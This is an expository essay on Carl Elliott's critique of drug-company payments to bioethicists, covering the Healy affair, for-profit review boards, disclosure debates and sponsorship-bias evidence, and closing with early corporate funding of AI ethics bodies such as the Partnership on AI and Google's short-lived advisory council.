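# Carl Elliott's critique of industry-paid bioethicists and the corporate funding of AI ethics

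## Drug-company money in bioethics and Elliott's 2001 article

Carl Elliott, a University of Minnesota philosopher with a medical degree, has argued since 2001 that bioethicists cannot credibly judge drug companies while taking their money. Bioethicists study or advise on moral questions in medicine and biology. Critics of technology companies now make a similar complaint about company-funded AI ethics, meaning research and advice on what AI systems and their makers should do. The medical dispute is about fifteen years older, so people have had more time to respond to its arguments and gather evidence.

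A few terms recur in both disputes. A person has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain, financially or otherwise, from violating the duties of their role, whether or not they do so. Regulatory capture occurs when overseers come to serve the organizations they oversee because they depend on those organizations for money, status or careers. An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Ethics washing means using ethical language or ethicists to look responsible while changing little, often to avoid regulation. Elliott described this practice in 2001 without using the term.

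Bioethicists began mostly as philosophers and other humanists whom hospitals consulted on difficult clinical cases, as Laurie Zoloth, a past president of the field's American society, recalled in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves*. By 2001 they also testified before Congress, advised the president and spoke to reporters almost daily. Anyone could take the title, since the job required no licence or particular degree. Yet the public often assumed that bioethicists were impartial, and some were horrified to be treated as "secular priests", according to Boyce (2001) in *And now, ethics for sale?*, a report for US News. That standing is worth money to a company with a controversial product, and Boyce found that critics and defenders of industry payments agreed that an ethicist lends a firm credibility. Companies working on cloning, stem cells or genetic databases also had real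 moral questions to ask ethicists.

### The payments

Elliott made his case in *Pharma Buys a Conscience* (2001), an article for the political magazine The American Prospect. His father was a family doctor, and Elliott grew up in a house full of drug-company Frisbees, pens and notepads. Like nearly every doctor, his father believed that the gifts did not influence him. Companies want doctors' goodwill because doctors write prescriptions, but Elliott wanted to know why they would also want the goodwill of a philosophy professor.

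Drug companies paid individuals consulting fees, honoraria and salaries, and also gave money to institutions. SmithKline Beecham gave $1 million for a genetics program at Stanford's bioethics center. The foundation of another drug company, Aventis, gave $587,870 to the Midwest Bioethics Center's Research Integrity Project. Evan DeRenzo, an ethicist at a Washington hospital, billed Janssen Pharmaceuticals by the hour for sitting in on meetings and reviewing research protocols. Boyce estimated the industry's recent gifts to bioethics centers at $2 million or more, and found consulting fees from $200 a day to contracts worth tens of thousands of dollars. These sums were very small by the industry's standards. Elliott mentions a psychiatry chairman at Brown University who reportedly earned over $500,000 from drug companies in 1998 alone.

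Elliott's most pointed example was Arthur Caplan, who directed the bioethics center at the University of Pennsylvania and advised doctors to refuse industry gifts. Caplan consulted for drug and biotech firms, and his center took money from Pfizer, AstraZeneca, Monsanto and half a dozen others. In his defense, Caplan told Boyce that his fees went to the center, that its researchers had complete freedom, and that newspapers stay balanced while they sell advertising. He thought the main problem with corporate money in bioethics was that there was too little of it. Researchers at the center told Boyce that they were about to publish findings critical of one sponsor, the genetics company deCODE. That counts in Caplan's favor, but one critical article doesn't show whether a center's need for future sponsors influences which projects it proposes.

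### The Healy case

The longest story in the article concerns David Healy, a psychiatrist and historian of psychiatry at the University of Wales. In 2000 Elliott helped put together a special issue on Prozac for the Hastings Center Report, the journal of a leading bioethics institute. Healy argued in his contribution that the makers of antidepressants had begun selling psychiatric illnesses in order to sell drugs. Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, then ended its yearly gift of $25,000 to the Hastings Center, the center's largest annual corporate donation, and gave the special issue as its reason. Some bioethicists were encouraged that the editors had published without regard to Lilly's reaction. Others thought that editors should never face such a choice, and that if they faced it often enough, the funders would get their way.

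Lilly had given larger sums to the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health, a teaching hospital of the University of Toronto that had recruited Healy to run its mood disorders program. The company had donated $1.5 million and had recently financed another $1.3 million of research there, the Canadian medical journal CMAJ reported. On November 30, 2000, Healy gave a lecture at the hospital in which he said he worried that Prozac could lead some patients to suicide. A week later the hospital withdrew the job by e-mail. Elliott wrote that outsiders could not know whether Lilly had intervened. He asked whether fear of losing future gifts counts as influence, and concluded that where medical centers depend so heavily on corporate money, its mere presence is enough to influence them.

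David Goldbloom, the hospital's physician-in-chief, gave its answer in a letter to Healy from the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (2001). He wrote that the search committee had known Healy's views on Prozac when it made the offer, and would never have made it if it had been afraid of Lilly. According to Goldbloom, Healy's future colleagues had since changed their opinion of him. They objected to "seemingly casual statements" about thousands of suicides and to a claim that antipsychotic drugs do more harm than good, and they did not want him to lead a clinical program. Goldbloom called the suggestion that the hospital had consulted Lilly "factually incorrect and odious".

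This defense is reasonable, but a committee can know a candidate's views and still learn later how much they might cost. The Guardian drew that conclusion at the time, as CMAJ noted. The hospital's president called the lecture "more extreme" than Healy's earlier statements, but he acknowledged to CMAJ that he had neither attended it nor heard a recording. The Canadian Association of University Teachers, in *Academic freedom in jeopardy at Toronto*, granted that Lilly might have had no part in the decision, but still objected because an employer had revoked a professor's job over the content of an academic talk.

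Healy sued, and the parties settled in April 2002. The university agreed to make him a visiting professor for one week a year over three years, and Healy "accepted assurances" that drug companies had played no role, according to Times Higher Education. He told the paper that he had never believed a company simply called the university.

James Coyne, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that Elliott had turned Healy into a martyr. His rebuttal, *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005), showed that Healy had financial interests too. Healy was a paid expert witness in lawsuits against Lilly and other manufacturers, and he had worked with many drug companies. One of them, Pharmacia, sold a rival antidepressant called reboxetine, which Healy had praised over drugs of Prozac's type in several papers that did not disclose the tie. Elliott's article mentioned the court work,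 but the Hastings Center Report had not told its readers about it, and its editor later conceded to Coyne in a private letter that there had been a conflict worth publishing. Coyne also attacked Healy's science, noting that a US judge had excluded his testimony in a suit against Pfizer because of flaws in his methods. But in March 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered the makers of ten antidepressants to warn of a possible increase in suicidal thoughts, as the McGill Reporter's *Just a spoonful of marketing* (2004) recounts. The order makes Healy's underlying worry look reasonable, though it does not support claims of thousands of deaths.

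Coyne's own account of Toronto has problems. He writes that Healy, in settling, announced that drug companies had played no role, but Healy only accepted other people's assurances that they hadn't. Coyne also suggests that Healy became less useful to the hospital after American regulators turned down reboxetine, but they did so in May 2001, five months after the hospital had withdrawn its job offer.

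The Hastings Center half of the story stands. A bioethics journal printed something despite a company's sponsorship, and the company stopped paying because of it. The Toronto half does not establish that Healy lost the job because of drug money. It does show that a hospital that had taken a sponsor's money could not convince the public of its innocence, and would have had that trouble even if every word of Goldbloom's letter was true. Coyne's lasting contribution was to apply Elliott's standard to Elliott's own example. A man whom lawyers pay to testify against a company has a financial interest in criticizing it, and readers of a bioethics journal had as much reason to know about that as about a consulting fee from Lilly.

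The clearest case of influence in Elliott's article is a different Toronto scandal, which he covers in only a few lines. The drug maker Apotex promised the university C$20 million, then threatened to withdraw it unless the university's president lobbied the federal government for patent rules that suited the company. The president did, and apologized publicly when the story came out. The motives in this case are clear, but getting a university president to lobby on patent law is quite different from changing an ethicist's opinion.

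### Review boards for hire

Elliott had served on the IRB of a psychiatric hospital, where he fought other members over placebos. The board was reviewing company-sponsored trials in which people with severe depression or acute psychosis would receive a placebo, sometimes for eight weeks. When a disease already has an effective treatment, he argued, researchers must test a new drug against that treatment, because a patient should not get worse care for having volunteered. He cited national, international and university guidelines that, he says, prohibited the trials. The board kept approving many of them, and the administration eventually dissolved it and appointed new members.

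Elliott explains the outcome by listing who gained. Placebo trials usually need fewer subjects, so they cost the sponsor less, and they brought the hospital income. Many board members ran such trials themselves or worked under psychiatrists who did, and researchers reportedly received between $1,000 and $6,000 for each patient they enrolled. Nearly everyone involved in the decision therefore had a reason to vote yes, but the list cannot show that this reason decided the votes, because supporters of the trials also had an argument. The FDA required placebo evidence before it would approve a new psychiatric drug, and it defended such trials unless they led to death or permanent disability. Elliott answered that the FDA was itself compromised, since companies paid it fees of more than $300,000 per drug. That may be so, but the fees do not refute the agency's scientific argument.

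The conflict of interest is plain in for-profit review boards, which review research protocols for a fee paid by the company whose research they review, about $1,200 per protocol in 2001. Unlike most hospital boards, they usually pay their members. Trudo Lemmens, a lawyer and bioethicist at the University of Toronto, told Elliott that nothing stopped companies from looking for the most lenient board, and that a member who objected too often could lose their seat. Elliott conceded that there was no evidence that for-profit boards performed worse than hospital boards.

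Five years later this concession was central to *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?* (2006), a debate in which Elliott and Lemmens opposed the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel. Emanuel said that boards should be judged by the quality of their review, but nobody had directly compared for-profit and not-for-profit boards on this. The available indicators favored the for-profit boards. Federal regulators had suspended research at Johns Hopkins, Duke and other universities but had never suspended a for-profit board, and the FDA had sent one warning letter to a for-profit board and hundreds to boards at not-for-profit institutions. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because not-for-profit boards were far more numerous and Emanuel gave no rates. His stronger point was that university boards have conflicts of interest too, since members judge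 their own colleagues and the institution wants the trial.

Lemmens and Elliott argued from cases, such as that of a large American research company that had trials approved by a board owned by the wife of one of the company's vice presidents. Emanuel answered that they had three anecdotes and no data on the major commercial boards. In their closing response, Lemmens and Elliott added that the biggest of those boards had reportedly reversed a decision under pressure from a sponsor. In a later exchange, *Research Ethics Boards* (2006), they said that even independent evidence that two for-profit boards performed well would not undermine their argument, because the conflict lies in the relationship between client and provider.

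*Human Subjects Research* (2009), testimony to a House subcommittee from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes an undercover test three years later. GAO investigators invented a medical device and a company to go with it, then sent a fictitious study to three independent boards. Two rejected it, and the third, a commercial board called Coast IRB, approved it unanimously, according to BioWorld. Two of the three boards did their job, which supports Emanuel's point. But a company that can choose its board needs only one lenient one, so good decisions by most boards don't protect research subjects. The Swiss canton of Basel had already drawn that conclusion and given its boards exclusive jurisdiction. This stops companies from shopping for a lenient board, and nobody has to prove that a board made a bad decision.

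The American system instead came to rely more on commercial boards, which reviewed 25% of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021. Two companies now handle nearly all the drug trials that go to for-profit review, according to the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*. No one has yet made the comparison that Emanuel asked for. In 2023, GAO found that the responsible federal agencies had not assessed how effective review boards are, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*.

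### Auditors and policemen

Thomas Donaldson, who directed the ethics program at the Wharton business school, offered a better defense of consulting than the claim that money never influences anyone. He compared ethics consultants to the outside accountants who audit a company's books. The company pays the accountants, he argued, but they depend on a reputation for integrity to get work, and that keeps the audit honest.

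Elliott answers that outsiders cannot check a moral opinion the way they can check a company's accounts. If a company falsifies its books and the accountant looks away, someone else can go through the same records and find out. Ethicists start from different religions, theories and politics, and any of them may have a change of mind for good reasons. When a consultant comes to agree with a client, an outsider therefore cannot tell whether the arguments or the money changed the consultant's mind. The company also does not have to corrupt anybody. Opinion in the field is so varied that a chief executive can hire an ethicist who already approves of the plan. Because that ethicist is sincere, there is no misconduct to damage their reputation.

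That last step does not assume bad character, and it is the hardest part of the argument to answer. Elsewhere Elliott overstates the contrast between ethicists and accountants, whose failures are not reliably detected either. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, some ten weeks after his article appeared, and the auditing firm Arthur Andersen had approved its accounts for years. Still, the failure was discovered and ruined Andersen, and it is difficult to imagine an ethicist's bad advice coming to light in that way. Readers can test the facts and reasoning in an ethicist's published paper, which is why Coyne endorses the motto "Judge the word, not the author", but they cannot check advice that only the client hears. Bias that nobody can detect in one person might also show up across a group, if ethicists with industry funding sided with industry more often than comparable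 colleagues without it. Elliott's article makes no such comparison, and it offers only a handful of stories to support the fear he reports that money wins in the long run.

His other main argument is meant to work without that evidence. Suppose a driver caught speeding pays a policeman to let it go, and the policeman keeps the money but issues the ticket anyway. He has still accepted a bribe, even though it did not change what he did. Elliott says this is wrong because people in positions of public trust must not have a financial interest in violating the duties of their role. They must also be seen not to have one, or the institution they represent will lose its standing. DeRenzo had told him that objectivity is a myth because everyone cares how things turn out. The example can serve as a reply to her, since a policeman may hold any views he likes about speeding so long as drivers are not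 paying him.

This is right about what a conflict of interest is, and it explains why a consultant's sincere "the money didn't affect me" doesn't settle the matter. But bioethicists may not resemble the policeman, who was paid to break a duty, whereas DeRenzo was paid for work. Elliott makes a closer comparison to judges, who would lose all credibility if corporate litigants paid their salaries, even if they judged honestly. Yet parties to a dispute do pay private arbitrators, and people accept this when both sides share the cost and choose the arbitrator together. The problem seems to arise when one side controls who judges and whether the pay continues, as with for-profit review boards and many company ethics panels.

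Unlike a police officer's duties, which are fixed by law, a bioethicist's duties depend on the role the person is filling at the time. Someone who openly works for a drug company and advises only that company betrays no public trust by taking a salary. Elliott answers that consultants seldom do only this. They also teach, sit on IRBs, write for journals and comment on the news, and in those roles students, colleagues and readers assume that the companies under discussion are not paying them. In 2001 most bioethics journals did not ask contributors about such payments, and whether disclosure would be enough was disputed over the following years. The policeman argument therefore applies to people who mix these roles, who in 2001 included a good many of the field's prominent figures, but it gives no reason to think that their conclusions were false.

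### Watchdogs and show dogs

Near the end of the article, Elliott writes that ethics consultants "look like watchdogs but can be used like show dogs". A company under attack can reply that it consulted a team of ethicists, and this defense works whether or not it took their advice. The show dog problem is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company hired an ethicist for guidance or for display. Elliott was blunter to the press that year, saying that bioethics boards "are used like show dogs", a remark quoted in First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*. His evidence supports only the milder claim that ethicists can be used this way.

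The ethicist may not be able to tell either. Elliott cites Zoloth's view that the real temptation in corporate work is honor and status more than money. An adviser who feels honored by an invitation has little reason to ask what it is for, and a field that comes to see such invitations as an honor is moving from critic to insider. Companies can capture ethicists this way, through their careers and standing, even if they work for free.

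Advanced Cell Technology, a Massachusetts cloning company, became an example while Elliott was writing. Glenn McGee, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, resigned from its ethics board in October 2000 after learning that the company was cloning endangered animals and had not kept the board informed. He made his resignation letter public in July 2001 and told Boyce that he was "clearly being used". The board's chairman, Ronald Green of Dartmouth, said that the company had set up the board to consider human embryos, not animals, and that it listened to the board's advice. The head of the company said that he valued the ethicists' help. A newspaper reader in 2001 had no way to find out which of them was right.

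## How Elliott extended the argument and how bioethicists answered, 2002 to 2013

### The task force on paid consulting

In 2001 the two American associations for bioethics set up a task force on consulting for private companies. Its ten members, led by Baruch Brody of Baylor University, published *Bioethics Consultation in the Private Sector* (Brody, Dubbler and colleagues, 2002) in the Hastings Center Report the following June. They endorsed paid consulting and approved of ethicists advertising their services. The two associations did not endorse these conclusions.

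The task force's main reason was that ethicists can affect what companies do only if they are "part of the dialogue". Elliott later quoted that phrase in *Not-So-Public Relations* (2003), an article for the online magazine Slate. The task force also thought that drug and biotech companies lacked the staff to handle ethical questions themselves. Arthur Caplan, one of its ten members, held that bioethicists cut off from industry lack the information they need. This argument has some merit, because companies develop drugs behind confidentiality agreements and an outsider may hear of a problem only once the product is on sale.

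Laurie Zoloth, another member, had defended the fees in an interview before the report came out. She said in *Bioethicists turn critical spotlight on themselves* that hospitals pay ethicists for their opinions, and she saw no reason to treat a drug company's fee differently, because "all money comes from somewhere". She advised ethicists to consult in groups, so that they would answer to colleagues as well as the client. She also called it "extremely important to disclose who you consult for".

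The task force did not follow that last piece of advice. Elliott wrote in the London Review of Books later in 2002 that eight of the ten authors had done the kind of corporate consulting the report was about, but "felt no need" to name the companies or the sums, although the journal's policy called for it. A commentary in the same issue, *Who will watch the watchers?* (2002), called the report's publication a "troubling moment" for the field. The authors were asking readers to trust ethicists with corporate money while withholding the facts readers needed to decide whether to trust the authors themselves, though this secrecy does not make their argument for engagement wrong.

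Elliott's reply attacked what he called "ethics-for-hire". He noted that the presidents of both associations at the time had been working for the biotech companies Geron and DNA Sciences. When friends who consulted for industry assured him that they had stopped many unethical practices and would give examples if their confidentiality agreements allowed it, he answered, "Perhaps." This is a fair response to the task force's main claim. Advisers may well change companies from the inside, but other people have no reason to believe this if the advisers can never say how.

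Elliott went further and wrote that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticized the industry paying for it. Anyone could check this claim against published work, and it later caused him trouble.

### Six problems

In 2004 Elliott collected his objections in a short paper, *Six problems with pharma-funded bioethics*. He had already argued some of them at length, in 2001 or in the London Review.

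The first problem is drug costs. According to the London Review of Books article, the drug business had earned the highest profit margins of any American industry for ten years, about 18%, and spending on prescriptions was growing by 10% a year. Whether such prices are fair is a large moral question, and ethicists who share in the profits have a reason to write about something else.

The second is conflict of interest, which Elliott had explained in 2001 with the bribed policeman. By 2002 he had also noticed that companies preferred to hire people with influence, such as directors of major centers, journal editors, members of national policy committees and authors of standard textbooks. A less famous ethicist could often give equally good advice, probably for less money. The pattern is what one would expect if companies were also buying influence, though famous ethicists may be famous because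 they are good.

Elliott's third concern is regulatory capture. The people whom bioethicists are supposed to watch are often richer and more respected than they are. Elliott argued that once being consulted by a chief executive helps an ethicist's career, the ethicist will give the client no more than an occasional quiet word of caution.

His fourth problem, dirty money, concerns where the fees come from. In the Slate article, Elliott listed the legal troubles of companies that sponsored Caplan's center at the University of Pennsylvania or its faculty's projects. The list, which Sheldon Rampton of PR Watch quoted, included fraud sanctions against AstraZeneca, a Nigerian lawsuit against Pfizer over research abuse, and allegations that GlaxoSmithKline had suppressed data on suicide in children. On this view, sharing in such profits is wrong even if the money never changes anyone's opinion.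 The objection is hard to limit, because drug money reaches nearly every American medical school, including Elliott's own.

The fifth, guide dog or show dog, is the problem described earlier. Outsiders cannot tell whether an ethicist is guiding the company or only making it look good.

The last problem is that selling moral advice turns it into a market good. Elliott compared this to hiring a friend, who can act the part but is not a real friend. Medieval Christians had a similar objection to simony, the sale of sacred things. This is the weakest of the six arguments as it stands, since universities pay moral philosophers and churches pay priests without anyone thinking the advice is fake. The argument is stronger when clients can stop buying advice they dislike.

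### Disclosure and a publication ban

Many critics of the payments wanted bioethicists simply to disclose them. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a campaign group, wrote to more than 125 bioethics institutions and journals asking about their financial ties, according to Cohen's *Ethics on the Corporate Payroll*. Elliott argued in the London Review of Books that the real problem was influence-peddling, which would continue in the open if the payments were disclosed. He thought disclosure forms would "ritualise" the payments and make them look like normal business.

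Later research gives this some support. The 2016 review *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* describes concerns that researchers who disclose a conflict may slant their presentation further to compensate, and that readers may trust them more as a result of the disclosure. In one study, disclosure hardly changed how lay readers interpreted research, and it eased the concerns of readers trained in ethics. That last result is close to what Elliott predicted, though a single small study is weak evidence.

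In July 2005 Elliott proposed a stronger remedy in the medical journal The Lancet. In *Should Journals Publish Industry-Funded Bioethics Articles?* (Elliott, 2005), he argued that they should not. He noted that Eli Lilly had funded an article on recruiting homeless people for research, Geron had funded one on stem cells, and antidepressant makers had funded one on placebo trials of mood-altering drugs. The authors had disclosed this funding, but he still saw no way for a reader to know whether to trust them. According to BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?*, he would keep disclosure as a warning sign, but research on doctors had convinced him that it does not remove bias. Doctors who accept a company's gifts prescribe more of its drugs, even when they believe the gifts have not influenced them.

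Glenn McGee, who edited the American Journal of Bioethics and had resigned from a cloning company's ethics board, was furious. In his reply, Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns Bioethics [and Other Fables]*, he accused Elliott of "McCarthyism" and of causing the loss of trust he claimed to be reporting. Elliott had been telling audiences that a crowd in Minnesota applauded when a lawyer boasted of having sued a bioethicist. McGee listened to the recording and heard laughter and one person clapping. He also pointed out that drug companies gave money to the medical school that paid Elliott's salary. He thought the religious right and the Bush administration were a much bigger threat to the independence of bioethics.

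McGee's best argument was that Elliott listed who had paid for articles without examining what the articles concluded. One of Elliott's own examples was an article on drug-company gifts to doctors that Pfizer had funded and McGee's journal had published. According to McGee, it found that the gifts were pervasive and unethical. Pfizer had therefore paid for criticism of its own industry's marketing, which Elliott had said in 2002 he had never seen a company do. One article does not show that funding is harmless, but it does show why Elliott's critique needed to examine the conclusions of the others.

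McGee was less convincing when he said he had tried "again and again" to think of a case in which industry money had changed bioethics, and could not. He ran a journal that published such work and had done some of it himself, so he was not the best person to judge. And if companies choose ethicists who already agree with them, no one's opinion has to change, so he would have no such case to recall.

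McGee did not mention another weakness of the proposed ban. It would remove the published work, which outsiders can check, but not the private advice, and companies could still cite their ethicists in press releases.

### Choosing the ethicist and choosing the question

Rasmussen (2006), in *Bioethics Consultation for Pharmaceutical Corporations*, was less alarmed than either man. She thought a corrupt ethicist was unlikely to cause a patient's injury, because the FDA is the public's main protection against drug companies. She also didn't expect many companies to buy opinions outright, since a favorable opinion has some value to a company but probably not enough to risk a scandal if the deal came out. She thought the profession's credibility was more likely to suffer, and that even a completely honest consultant could damage it.

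She worried more about "cherry picking", the tactic Elliott had described in 2001, in which a company hires an honest ethicist who already agrees with it. She pointed out that the ethicist may not know why the company called. She found no good solution. Making companies hire ethicists who disagree with them would mostly produce disagreement, and no one can check afterwards who was right, as they can when a doctor recommends a treatment. She concluded that on questions that depend on basic values, such as embryo research, an ethicist can lay out the arguments but cannot settle the matter.

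At least one client agreed. In *Does Money Make Bioethics go 'Round?* (2008), De Vries and Keirns quote the biotech entrepreneur Michael West as saying of ethics panels, "It all depends on who you pick."

Rasmussen's reliance on the FDA is reasonable for drug safety, but it does not help with moral questions outside the agency's job, such as what a drug should cost. Lilly's campaign for Xigris, which Elliott had described in Slate in 2003, involved that question. Xigris treated sepsis, which killed more than 200,000 Americans a year. It cost $6,800 per treatment, while standard care cost $50 a day, and according to Rampton's summary of the article, it may not have worked any better. Lilly hired a public relations firm, which based its campaign on the idea that not using the drug was unethical. Lilly also put $1.8 million into a Values, Ethics and Rationing in Critical Care Task Force, in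 which bioethicists and physicians would study how hospitals ration expensive treatments.

Three years later Robert Danner, an infectious-disease expert at the National Institutes of Health speaking as a private citizen, said that the public relations firm had spread the message that doctors were being forced to ration Xigris, and that the task force had promoted it. Lilly denied directing the task force, according to KPBS's *Lilly Promoted Drug Under False Pretenses* (2006). A spokeswoman said the company "gave a grant to these groups and off they went to do their work".

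Even if that is true, the grant could still have served Lilly without the ethicists saying anything good about Xigris. If they discussed in public how hospitals ration life-saving drugs, people would assume that Xigris was a life-saving drug and that hospitals were the problem. When Lilly withdrew Xigris in October 2011, the bioethicist Howard Brody pointed out in a post, quoted in Salty Current's *Corporate ethics* (2011), that the company could have lowered the price. De Vries and Keirns worry more generally that corporate sponsors may pose narrow questions designed to produce a particular finding. Disclosure does little about a sponsor's influence over which papers get written, and reading those papers for bias may not reveal it either, because they can be honest and well argued.

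### Judges, lawyers and scholars

Elliott returned to the subject in his book *White Coat, Black Hat* (2010). Its chapter on ethicists focuses on what happens to critics who become trusted advisers. They come to like the people they advise and gradually to resemble them, until "moral compromise will be unnecessary, because there will be little left to compromise". He suggests that if bioethicists were really telling powerful people unwelcome truths, some would have suffered for it. His own 2001 article describes a partial exception, the Hastings Center, which lost its Lilly money over the Prozac issue.

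*Reading "White Coat, Black Hat"*, a Scientific American review by a philosopher who mostly admired the book, disputed the claim that nobody can audit an ethicist. A client or reader can ask for the argument behind an opinion, and can ask an ethicist who has changed position why they did so and what would change their mind back. This is good advice, though the reviewer conceded that someone arguing in bad faith could imitate all of it.

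In 2012 Elliott criticized a Pfizer fellowship in bioethics worth $100,000 over two years, for research on ethical issues including conflicts of interest. It went to a University of Pennsylvania researcher sponsored by Ezekiel Emanuel, who had opposed Elliott earlier over for-profit review boards. According to Cook in *Should Big Pharma fund bioethics?*, Elliott complained that ties to industry had become "a mark of professional success" while criminality in the drug business was rising.

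Rob MacDougall of Cape Breton University gave the most philosophical reply in *Industry Funding and Partiality in Bioethics* (2013), starting from Elliott's comparison of bioethicists to judges. Everyone agrees that judges must be impartial, he argued, so rules against paying them make sense, but bioethicists have no such agreement about their own job. Some think they should be activists for the poor or the vulnerable, which makes them more like public interest lawyers, who may take money from the side they represent. A rule against industry funding would therefore settle an open dispute by regulation and exclude some views from it. MacDougall added that drug companies, their employees and the patients they help might someday need a bioethicist to represent them as well.

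Elliott (2013), in *On Pharma-Funded Ethicists*, spent much of his answer on sarcasm and on the $19.8 billion in federal penalties that drug companies had paid over twenty years. He argued briefly that conflict-of-interest rules aim to keep money from compromising professional duties, not to achieve perfect impartiality. Giving them up because nobody is impartial would be like giving up showers because nobody is perfectly clean. He added that the concern about funding applies even if bioethicists are seen as scholars rather than judges, since nobody would trust tobacco-funded scientists on the health effects of smoking.

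Other critics supplied more of the reasoning. Evans (2013), in *Being and Becoming Compromised*, distinguished being partial from being compromised. Everyone is partial to their own arguments, but a payment can give someone a hidden reason for a view they present as scholarship. Hills (2013), in *Corruption in a Bioethics Free-For-All*, noted that bioethicists also help write policy, so on the legal analogy they are sometimes lawmakers as well as advocates. Hills added that nobody licenses bioethicists or can discipline them.

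MacDougall protested in a comment on Evans that he had never recommended taking industry money and had argued only against prohibiting it. That narrower argument has some merit, particularly against a ban on publishing. His comparison to lawyers is weaker, because a court knows whom each lawyer represents and hears the other side, while readers of a bioethics journal often didn't know who was paying or who had been left out. The homeless people in Lilly's research also had no sponsor of comparable size.

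When a reader objected that believing in a cause is different from being paid to support it, MacDougall replied that the two are hard to separate. He said Caplan, for example, was good at finding companies that already supported his agenda, so money could not be the main explanation for Caplan's views. That may clear Caplan of selling opinions, but it also describes Rasmussen's cherry picking from the ethicist's side.

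### The evidence from drug trials

By 2013 the two sides had argued for more than a decade about whether money changes what ethicists conclude, but neither had measured it. Researchers have measured something similar for drug studies. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, the standard source, last updated in 2017, pooled 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding.

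| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favorable on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results favorable on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies reported favorable efficacy results 27% more often. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Sponsored studies were no worse on the usual checks of method and better on blinding, which keeps patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. The reviewers concluded that industry sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks miss.

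Another possible explanation is that companies test different drugs, or test them against different alternatives. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by comparing similar trials within the same meta-analysis. It covered 2,725 trials and divided the estimated effect in commercially funded trials by the estimated effect in the rest, so a ratio below 1 means the funded trials made the treatment look better. The overall ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no difference. But where the funder was likely to have influenced the trial directly, the ratio was 0.88, an exaggeration of about 12%. For commercial funding as such it was 1.06, again compatible with no difference. A larger project, Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues' *Association Between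 Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, reported a preliminary ratio of 0.90 in 2022, based on about a fifth of its data.

These results support Elliott's argument less than the Cochrane figures alone would suggest. He had written of Toronto that the mere presence of corporate money was enough to influence a medical center. In the 2023 review, the exaggeration appeared where funders could affect a trial's design, conduct, analysis or reporting, but did not clearly appear where they only provided money. If the same pattern holds in ethics, a grant with no conditions would be less worrying than a contract in which the company sets the question and sees the draft.

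On the other hand, a trial's data limit what its authors can claim, and ethics articles mostly lack such data. The last row of the table may therefore be the most relevant. It shows that sponsored studies more often had conclusions that did not match their results, and drawing conclusions is most of what an ethicist does. This is only an analogy, and it rests on six papers.

In 2008 Richard Sharp and colleagues counted who had paid for empirical research in bioethics journals from 1990 to 2004. Theirs is the only empirical study of bioethics that figures in the dispute, and it did not compare the conclusions of funded and unfunded authors. They found that the funders were mostly governments, foundations and universities, and concluded that the data did not support widespread fears of an industry takeover. De Vries and Keirns objected that the study had left out the 94.7% of articles that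 were not empirical, along with teaching, books and confidential consulting, and that it relied on what authors had chosen to disclose.

So Elliott's claim that money changes ethicists' conclusions is an inference from evidence about doctors and drug trials. The inference is plausible, since ethicists have no obvious immunity to pressures that affect doctors. Part of the claim would not be hard to test. Researchers could collect the published articles on a single question, such as placebo trials or gifts to doctors, hide the authors and funders, and have readers score how favorable each article's conclusions are to industry. They could then compare the scores of funded and unfunded authors. A difference could still reflect whom the companies chose to fund, so the researchers would also need to know what the funded authors thought before they were funded.

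## Technology companies begin to fund AI ethics, 2016 to 2023

Large technology companies began paying for work on AI ethics about fifteen years after Elliott's first article. In September 2016 Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft formed the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies together with universities and campaign groups to recommend good practice. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that by 2019 the partnership had more than 100 member organizations, over half of them human rights groups.

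In 2017 donors raised $26 million for the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, a fund based at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Etulain, Barry and Horváth (2022), who evaluated the fund for its donors, list $10 million each from Reid Hoffman, a cofounder of LinkedIn, and Luminate, a philanthropy founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar's group. Two foundations gave the rest. None of the money came from companies, though Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board.

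The companies' own efforts grew in 2018, a bad year for their reputations. The public learned that a political marketing firm had obtained Facebook data on more than 50 million people, that Google was supplying the Pentagon with software for combat zones, and that Amazon was selling facial recognition to police. The companies published ethical principles and released software for detecting bias. In January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics institute in Munich, according to The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Two months later Amazon and the US National Science Foundation jointly funded $20 million of research on fairness. By comparison, Boyce estimated in 2001 that the drug industry had recently given $2 million or more to all bioethics centers combined.

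In spring 2019, Google appointed eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, hoping to avoid another backlash like the one over its Pentagon work. It scrapped the council about a week later, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Employees had objected to one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on LGBT rights, and another member had resigned. The council ended too soon to show whether Google would have followed its advice. A company can evidently abolish such a panel as easily as it creates one, much as Elliott's hospital dissolved his review board, although Google did so because it was giving in to its critics.

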